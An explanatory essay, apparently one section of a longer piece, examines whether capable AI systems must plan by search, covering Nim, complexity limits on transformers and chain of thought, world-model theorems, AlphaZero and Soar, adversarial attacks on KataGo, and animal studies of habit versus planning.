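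The rule works for three reasons. If every column is even, any move changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, a player can always make them all even by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, so the heap shrinks and the move is legal. When no counters are left, every column is even. A player who starts with an odd column can therefore make every column even on each turn, and so take the last counter.

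With thirty heaps of up to 1,023 counters each, Nim has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ positions, more than the number of atoms in the universe. No player could store a move for each one, yet applying the rule to any of them takes only a few hundred simple steps. The compression argument is also weak support for search. A program that searches the game and one that applies the rule each take a few lines of code, so a preference for short programs barely favors either.

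A learner that judges new positions by their resemblance to old ones might still fail to find the rule, because positions that look almost identical can have opposite results. If every column is even, the player to move is losing, but with one more counter in any heap, that player would be winning.

Search also works better when the rules change. Suppose players may now take no more than two counters at a time. With heaps of 1 and 5, the old rule says to take four counters from the larger heap, which is now illegal. After a one-line change, a searching program finds that taking one counter from the larger heap wins. A player who knows only the old rule has to discover the new game's shortcut, which is to divide each heap by three and apply the exclusive-or rule to the remainders.

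### The cost of running time

Search also becomes impractical when there are too many possibilities. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish working out its first move. Block cites Newell and Simon's view that the job of intelligence is to keep such searches from growing out of control. The shortest program is therefore often useless in practice, and a solver with limited time has to do some of the work in advance and store the results.

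In Dong and colleagues' environment, planning reduces the storage needed but takes more computation. With H = 20, a planner that looks ten steps ahead can use a stored function with 2,048 pieces instead of two million, but if it checks every possible sequence of actions, it has to try 1,024 before each move. Each further step of planning halves the storage and doubles the number of sequences to check.

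Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on description length to favour searchers and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be a searcher. They call this speculative, but search does spend computation on options that it then rejects, and an ideal circuit would do no unnecessary computation.

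The balance also depends on how a system runs. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers spent far more computation on training most models than on running them, which favoured doing the optimising in advance. They expected a system that can save intermediate results to have more room for search, because it doesn't have to finish its work in one go. A language model can save such results in its written reasoning.

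### When a shortcut exists

The counting argument establishes only that a system which handles an enormous range of cases must compute its answers, because it cannot look them all up. Whether it must search to do so depends on whether the domain has a shortcut that the system can find. Addition and Nim have shortcuts, but nobody knows of one for the SHA-256 game, in which each move scrambles a string beyond recognition. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for tasks like the SHA-256 game but false for tasks like addition.

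It is hard to tell in advance which kind of task one faces, because a shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time. One example, which Levesque mentions, is multiplying large numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about a million steps for two 1,000-digit numbers. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a method that takes about 57,000.

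On an unfamiliar problem, the solver may have to find the shortcut while working, and this can require a search. But someone who looks for a pattern in lost Nim positions is searching over hypotheses, not over the outcomes of actions. A system could be very good at this kind of search without being a planner in the sense that worries safety researchers.

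## What theorems show about step-by-step computation and world models

Premise 4 is that when learned responses aren't enough to solve a task, only search over consequences can solve it. Two groups of theorems are relevant to this premise. One concerns problems that require many sequential steps, and the other concerns whether an agent that can reach many different goals must have a world model.

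Repeated squaring shows why some work has to be done in order. Suppose we start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, divide by 77 and keep the remainder. The results repeat in a cycle of four (9, 4, 16, 25), so the millionth result is 25. But if the divisor is a 600-digit product of two secret primes, the cycle is usually far too long to find, and nobody has published a way to reach the millionth result much faster than by squaring a million times. A million helpers would hardly speed this up, because each squaring uses the result of the one before.

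Other problems take fewer rounds than they seem to. Suppose a magician hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. One person following the ball needs 1,024 steps. But 512 helpers could each combine two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, and 256 could then combine those results in pairs. After ten rounds one rearrangement would remain, and doubling the number of swaps would add only one more round.

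In a transformer's forward pass, each layer processes the whole input at once, but the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. If a problem needs more sequential steps as it grows, a single pass will eventually have too few layers.

### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists group problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Each class in this table includes all the problems in the rows above it.

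| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Does the input contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1 | Are there more 1s than 0s? |
| L | A computer with room in memory for only a few positions in the input | Is there a route through a maze of two-way passages? |
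| NL | The same computer with the power to guess correctly | Is there a route through a maze of one-way passages? |
| P | A computer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length | What does a given logic circuit output? |
| PSPACE | A computer whose memory grows no faster than a fixed power | Can the player solve this Sokoban puzzle? |
| EXPTIME | A computer whose running time may grow exponentially | Who wins from this position in chess on a board of any size? |

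In AC0 and TC0, the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the number of layers must stay constant. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that the extra type of gate in TC0 allows counting within a single layer.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if the network has fixed depth and its internal numbers gain digits only slowly as the input gets longer. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended this limit to numbers with far more digits than anyone could use in practice. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues proved that if the number of digits is fixed, one forward pass can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class, so it cannot tell whether a long enough string has more 1s than 0s.

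Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the fact that hardware can process all parts of a transformer's input in parallel, which makes transformers practical to train at great scale. They expect any other design that suits training at that scale to have similar limits.

### What written reasoning adds

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new forward pass can read what earlier passes produced. Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. The model can work through the gates one at a time, looking up each gate's inputs in its own text, applying the gate and writing down the result. In their experiments, written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating circuits, especially for networks with few layers.

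Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer gains much less power from a few intermediate steps than from many. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about twenty steps for a million symbols), the transformer stays within L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. It gains real power on sequential problems once the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length.

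A larger budget of reasoning steps makes more problems solvable, however large the budget already is. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for an input of length n, some problems can be solved in about n^2.02 steps of written reasoning but not in n². The same holds for any reasonable budget of at least n steps and any small increase in the exponent.

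Their proof relies on the fact that transformers and Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can simulate each other. A transformer needs about t steps of reasoning to simulate t steps of a machine, and a machine needs at most about t³ steps to simulate t steps of reasoning. By the time hierarchy theorem, a machine with t⁹ steps can solve a problem that a machine with t³ steps cannot, so a transformer with t⁹ steps of reasoning can solve a problem that one with t steps cannot. To show that smaller increases also help, Le and colleagues add filler symbols to the input. They show that if one small increase in the number of steps added nothing, the next would add nothing either, and so on up to t⁹, which would contradict the earlier result.

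### The separations nobody has proved

The claim that a single pass is too shallow to evaluate an arbitrary logic circuit depends on TC0 being smaller than P, which almost all theorists believe but nobody has proved. If the two classes were equal, a shallow circuit with enough gates could compute anything that a deep circuit of reasonable size can. The claim that a logarithmic number of reasoning steps cannot find routes through mazes with one-way passages rests on another unproved assumption, that L is smaller than NL.

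One advantage of written reasoning can be proved without such an assumption. A Turing machine can imitate a single forward pass in roughly n² steps, so by the time hierarchy theorem, about n³ steps of written reasoning can solve some problem that no single pass can. But that problem may require more total computation without requiring more of it to be done in sequence.

AI systems proved several famous results in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but did not settle these questions. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (November 2026) lists AC0, TC0, L and P as successive classes and marks only the gap between AC0 and TC0 as proved. In October, OpenAI had shown that randomness adds no power to a computer in class L, which leaves open whether L is smaller than P. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computations that use only addition and multiplication.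 Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such computations could be much weaker than ordinary logic circuits, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

The best-known open question is whether P is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Proving that P is smaller than NP would still not show that TC0 is smaller than P.

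The autumn also gave a reason for caution about unproved assumptions. Researchers had derived many results from the exponential-time hypothesis. It said that 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of simple conditions, takes time exponential in n. OpenAI refuted it in October with a faster method. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the results derived from it could still be true. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%.

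### Chess and Sokoban on boards of any size

Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so theorists study chess on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, provided that no rule cuts long games short. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no method can decide every such position in time polynomial in the board's size. Therefore, neither a single forward pass nor written reasoning of polynomial length can decide every position.

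Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle can be solved, on boards of any size, is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and some puzzles need exponentially many moves. PSPACE is provably larger than L, so no fixed-depth transformer can decide every case correctly in one pass. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm could.

These limits apply to every method, including search, so the theorems give no reason to expect a system that searches rather than one that relies on heuristics.

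These theorems also imply little about the positions that people meet. An ordinary chessboard has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so a result about growth with board size doesn't constrain it. Even on larger boards, the theorems require only that some positions be hard. The proofs construct these by arranging pieces or boxes so that play carries out a logical calculation. Positions from normal games need not resemble them.

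Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that existing tools often solve or nearly solve practical cases of problems such as planning a salesman's route, even though these problems are among the hardest in NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he says that P ≠ NP could be true even if such tools and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. A network that plays ordinary chess well in a single pass would therefore not contradict any of these theorems.

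### Sequential steps and search

Repeated squaring may take a million steps, but it never involves comparing two options. Neither does evaluating a logic circuit, because each gate has exactly one correct value. A system that needs written reasoning for such problems needs time and working memory, but it doesn't need to search, so a long text before an answer might contain only arithmetic.

Search doesn't always need many sequential steps. In the SHA-256 game described earlier, 1,024 processors could each follow a different sequence of ten moves at the same time, and ten rounds of comparison would then identify the best first move.

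A transformer can use its width in a similar way. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that the distance a transformer can look ahead in a network of points and links can grow exponentially with its number of layers. This can happen when a layer can join routes that earlier layers found, much as the helpers combined pairs of swaps. Twenty rounds of doubling would cover routes of more than a million links. The limits on a single pass therefore still allow a fair amount of planning inside it, at least on problems of moderate size.

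### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that can pursue many different goals. For such agents, the result counts against the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

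The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the current state, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The definition matters because people also use the term for video generators and several other kinds of system (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

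The agent is a fixed policy that receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal is a chain of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the chain. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in one example where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

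An observer can recover the world model by offering the agent either-or goals and watching what it does. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with a probability the observer doesn't know. The agent's goal is to pull the lever ten times and see the hatch open either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one alternative, and a perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. If the true probability is 0.7, it chooses as follows.

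| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The agent switches at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10, without looking inside the agent or touching the lever. The estimate is less precise if the agent is less competent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. This holds at k = 6 and k = 7, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

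Longer goals make the estimate more precise. Richens and colleagues proved that its error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half, the bound works out like this.

| Goal depth (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.71 is no better than a blind guess, but at a depth of 1,001, even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode a fairly accurate model. In experiments, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n as agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that were much less competent than the theorem assumes.

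Rare events are an exception. For a perfect agent, a depth of 101 and an event with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore perform well with almost no information about unlikely outcomes, which may be the ones that matter in unfamiliar situations.

Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a world model from an agent that is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each action is to work.

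*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random. It also shows that agents competent at a narrower range of goals contain enough information for an observer to compute a model.

### Containing a model and using it

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy determines the probabilities, so an observer with enough time can work them out. The theorems don't show that the agent uses those probabilities to predict what its options would lead to. A lookup table covering every goal and every history would satisfy all the assumptions, and the either-or method would extract an accurate model from it, even though the table predicts nothing.

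A real agent would have to compress such a table, but the theorem doesn't show whether the agent would use a world model and a planner or a compact rule like the one for Nim.

The theorem also covers only novel goals in a world whose probabilities stay the same. If the keeper walls off a box in the rat's maze, the model an observer could extract from the rat's policy is out of date. How quickly the rat recovers depends on whether it plans with a map of its own. The theorem can't establish whether it does, because an observer might have extracted equally good maps from a planning rat and a habitual one before the box was walled off.

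## How search is turned into stored skill, and what is lost

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell called stored knowledge *preparation* and search *deliberation*. He drew them as the axes of a graph on which each curve joins the combinations that give equal performance. A chess player with more stored knowledge can therefore search less and play just as well.

Strong chess programs have combined search and stored skill in very different proportions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero was still the stronger player because its neural network was so good at choosing which moves to examine, as *Learning to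 Play* (2026) recounts.

Preparation can also make deliberation faster. In the 1950s Newell noticed that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) describes how a chance discussion of this figure, about twenty years later, led to the chess machine Hitech. Hitech's hardware stored all of these moves and tested them all at once against the current position. The machine still searched, but it did not have to work out the legal moves from scratch at every step.

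### Soar: search when stuck, then store a rule

From 1983 Newell worked with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom on Soar, a program that automatically turns deliberation into preparation. Soar acts on stored if-then rules as long as they single out one action. If no rule applies, or two options tie, it reaches an *impasse* and creates a *substate*. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes the substate as a workspace that records the reason for the impasse and that Soar removes once it has resolved the problem. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) explains that Soar can use the substate to plan, consult its memory or try things out in the world. Soar then stores the solution as a new rule, a step called *chunking*.

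Suppose Soar controlled the searching rat in the maze described earlier. At junction A, Soar has no preference between left and right, so it searches the map, finds the route to the five-pellet box and turns left. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), chunking stores the conditions on which a result depended. The new rule might be to turn left at A if the map shows five pellets on the left and no more than three on the right. On the next trip, the rule applies immediately. If the rat later sees the wall and corrects its map, the rule no longer applies and Soar searches again.

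This safeguard covers only the factors included in the original search. If the keeper adds a door that shuts at noon, and the search didn't include the time of day, the rat will keep following the rule and going left all afternoon.

Newell's group tested Soar on a practical task by rebuilding part of R1, a program that worked out how to configure computer systems. Laird and Rosenbloom report that chunking compiled general but slow knowledge into fast, shallow knowledge. A later Soar system learned more than 10,000 rules, and in some applications matching did not slow as the number of rules grew.

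### How AlphaZero learns from its own searches

AlphaZero stores the results of search in a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats the following cycle.

1. The network proposes moves for the current position.
2. A tree search explores the consequences of those moves and usually arrives at a better set of probabilities.
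3. The program picks a move using the improved probabilities, and continues in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The next search starts from the improved network.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in a later program, MuZero, in which search provides better training targets and training on them improves the next search.

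The search in step 2 consists of many *visits*. On each visit, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average score of every move along the path. To choose which move to follow, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

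Suppose there are two moves and c is 1. The network strongly favours move A, but A allows a damaging reply. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each move's average score stays the same throughout the search.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability (P) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average score in the search (Q) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Visits out of 100 (n) | 24 | 76 |
| New training target | 0.24 | 0.76 |

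After 100 visits, the formula gives 0.40 + 0.80 × 10/25 = 0.720 for A and 0.70 + 0.20 × 10/77 = 0.726 for B, so the next visit goes to B. The training target is each move's share of the visits, so the network learns to favour B in this position and similar ones.

The target leaves out the reason for the change. The search tree contained the reply that makes A a bad move, but the network is trained only on the two shares and, later, the result of the game. Unlike a Soar rule, the target doesn't include conditions that would show when the lesson no longer applies.

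DeepMind measured how much AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that preceded AlphaZero, depended on search for its playing strength. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. The lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Taken literally, these ratings mean that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

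Later networks play better without search than earlier ones did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, assess KataGo, a free Go program that learns much like AlphaZero. They rate its network alone as comparable to a top-100 European player in one passage and as competitive with top professionals in another. With a modest amount of search, it plays better than any human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 search visits per move.

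### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training can replace search during play. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against one another. On the 9×9 board he also varied the size of the search during play from 1 position to 512.

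Each tenfold increase in computing during training replaced about a fifteenfold increase during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions the network might meet. But training is done once, and the network uses the result in every later game.

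The exchange takes more computing as the game grows. With the size of the search held constant, the computing needed to train a perfect player rose sevenfold with each step in board size. Every network, including those that later played without search, learned from searches of 64 positions. Jones therefore measured the exchange between search during training and search during play, and did not test whether a player could become as good without any search.

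A larger store of skill can also take longer to use. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that training larger networks for less time could make better use of a fixed training budget in Connect Four and Pentago. They add that a larger network needs more computing for each evaluation. When time per move is limited, the search can therefore make fewer visits.

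### Planning in training and planning in play

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the benefits of planning during training from those of planning during play. They studied MuZero, which resembles AlphaZero but learns its own world model instead of being given the rules. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They compared versions of MuZero that used tree search for different purposes, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the complete program scores 100.

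| Where MuZero used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, though it looked one step ahead to set training targets | 46.7 |
| Only to set training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes in training | 90.3 |
| For both purposes in training, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. A search can compare actions to produce better training targets and lead the program into situations it can learn more from. Planning during the final test helped only a little on most tasks, but it helped a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where the program must swing a two-jointed arm upright.

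Even in training, the search often didn't need to be deep. Looking two steps ahead produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments, including some that seem to need careful reasoning, may not test that reasoning thoroughly. This would limit what we can conclude about hard tasks from scores in those environments.

They also tested whether planning helped in new situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then tested them on mazes of a different kind. Planning with the learned world model helped slightly up to 125 simulated paths per move. Beyond that, performance fell sharply because the model's errors built up along the paths. Planning with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained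 directly on the new mazes, and fell at 3,125 paths per move.

Perfect predictions were not enough because the search also relied on learned estimates of which moves were promising and how good each position was. Hamrick and colleagues showed this in another experiment by replacing MuZero's selective search with one that tried every move equally, and giving it the perfect simulator. Performance fell sharply, and in Sokoban a search that tried each of the five possible moves once did much worse than the network on its own. The network's estimates were probably least reliable for moves it would rarely choose, and the new search tried those moves as often as any others.

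This is a problem for the idea that search takes over where learned responses fail. Hamrick and colleagues point out that a search guided by poor estimates will do worse in new situations, while a network whose estimates carry over well may not need the search. The difficulty is greatest when a search has to stop long before the end of the problem. A search small enough to run to the end can use the actual result instead of an estimate, as in the small Nim game described earlier.

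### A trap that superhuman Go programs miss

Wang and colleagues found a clear example of stored skill failing in a familiar game. They trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Their program lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo in almost every game.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds this ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

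More search helped KataGo, but not by much.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but KataGo still lost most games with over 2,000 times the search it needs to be far stronger than any human in normal play. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

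Search helped so little because the same network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search gives few visits to moves that would rescue the ring and high scores to positions where it can no longer be saved. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so the error comes from misjudging positions, not from mispredicting how a move changes the board.

Search works better against shorter traps. Tseng and colleagues later trained an attacker that gets KataGo to give up two stones for no good reason. KataGo then cannot capture one stone in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell faster than the ring attacks' did as KataGo searched more. The likely reason, according to a comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that the mistake becomes apparent within two or three moves.

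### Defences against the ring attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started some of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, the attacker and KataGo took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program using a transformer, to find out whether the standard type of network caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each program, which played with 65,536 visits per move.

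| Defence | Games won by a new ring attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer in place of the usual network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker trained with less compute beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. The additional training had apparently improved the network's judgement enough for a larger search to defeat most attacks, at least from that attacker.

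Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play causes the weakness. A program that practises against copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that builds such traps, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in normal games but fails for rings. The different rings look much alike to a human, and even beginners can learn to avoid them. People can also use this skill to attack. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help.

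The ring positions are unfamiliar to KataGo, even though the rules and the board are unchanged. Millions of search visits often fail to make up for not having learned a pattern that people can learn from a few examples. This counts against the simple form of premise 4, in which search supplies whatever learned responses lack.

### When the search happened earlier

KataGo's network can play strong Go without any tree search, but it learned to do so by imitating the results of millions of searches. Chess networks trained to imitate an engine also depend on earlier search. Playing well without searching therefore does not show that search was unnecessary, because the search may have taken place during training or in another system.

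The claim that solving hard, novel tasks requires search is impossible to refute if all earlier trial and selection counts as search, because someone could follow Campbell and trace every skill back to it. To test the claim, we have to count only search over consequences and ask how well a system can do if neither it nor its teachers ever used it.

Whether a program can play well without search seems to vary from game to game. In 2019 *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reported that model-free methods were still far behind in chess and Go. But in 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego through model-free learning, with no tree search in training or in play. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Stratego players also cannot see the identities of their opponent's pieces,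 which makes ordinary tree search difficult to apply. DeepNash's result therefore does not show that model-free learning would work as well in Go.

When the search took place matters for the safety argument. If it all happened in training, the finished system might perform well without being a planner, and overseers would find no plan inside it. But developers can do the searching in advance only if they can produce enough practice problems that resemble the real one. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself and score each one exactly, but millions of scored attempts at curing cancer would be possible only in simulations, which may leave out the obstacles that matter. For a problem like that, the system has to apply skills learned elsewhere, or do much of the searching or real trials while it works.

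## Planning and habit in animals and people

A Go program can play millions of practice games, but a rat gets only a few hundred trips through a maze. Many early psychologists nevertheless thought that rats learned only by practice. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) traces this view to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action when a reward follows it. A rat that learned only in this way would have stored responses but no mental map of the maze.

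The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn what leads where. He and his colleagues let rats explore a maze without food, then added food and checked whether the rats could head straight for it (recounted in Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026, *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*). They also tested whether rats could take shortcuts and find ways round obstacles. Tolman concluded that rats build a "cognitive map" of their surroundings.

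Some of the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1946 Tolman's group trained rats to reach food by one path, then offered them many paths that fanned out. The group argued that the rats had learned where to expect food and had not just memorised a chain of turns. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* points out that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, and that results on cognitive maps have never been simple. A rat can also head in the direction of food without knowing how the paths connect.

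### Making the food unwanted

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test that used a lever instead of a maze. They trained hungry rats to press the lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind for free. They then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused it. When the lever was put back, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had learned to refuse the pellet they used to get by pressing pressed less than rats that had learned to refuse the free one.

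Illness had not simply made the rats sluggish, because rats that had learned to dislike the free pellets had been just as ill. The rats had no lever to press while they were learning to dislike the pellet, so they could not have linked pressing itself with feeling sick. The lever was disconnected in the final test, so they could not find out by pressing it that it now produced a pellet they disliked. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is bad.

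This is a *revaluation test*. The experimenter changes the value of an outcome, or the route to it, and checks whether the animal behaves differently before it has any new practice. Walling off the five-pellet box in the rat's maze was another such test.

Adams later found that the amount of training matters. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises subsequent findings that rats press a lever less for unwanted food after moderate training, but after very long training they press as much as ever and may keep working for pellets they would leave uneaten.

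Later experiments have not always found this pattern. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training, and only those trained for 8 days responded to a change in the food's value. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice pressed the lever less after such a change if their training had been short but not if it had been long, as Adams would have expected. But after at least 100 sessions, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk their fill of it. With more training, some of these rats became more sensitive to the change in value and others less.

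Continued pressing shows that the food's current worth doesn't influence the choice, but not what does. It could be a stored value or, as Pereira and colleagues note, just a tendency to repeat what the animal did before. The rat may still know what the lever does, as planning would require, but not be using that knowledge.

### Three ways to value an action

The standard model-free method, which *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* sets out in full, adjusts a stored value after each step. Let Q(s, a) be the stored value of action a in situation s. If the action brings reward r and leads to situation s′, where the animal next takes action a′, then

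new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, which is what the animal got, including the value of where it ended up, minus what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. The habitual rat in the maze used a very similar formula with α = ½. Many neuroscientists think the brain chemical dopamine carries a signal like the prediction error.

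A model-based method works the value out afresh from predictions. If reward comes only at the end, the formula in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* amounts to

Q(s, a) = the sum, over each possible next situation s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × the value of the best action in s′

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For a longer problem, the planner applies the formula again at each later step.

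The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between the two. The animal stores M(s, s′), the number of visits it expects to make to s′ if it starts from s and behaves as usual, with distant visits counting for less. It stores the reward in each place, R(s′), separately. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the value of a situation, leaving aside rewards that depend on the action taken, as

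V(s) = the sum, over every s′, of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

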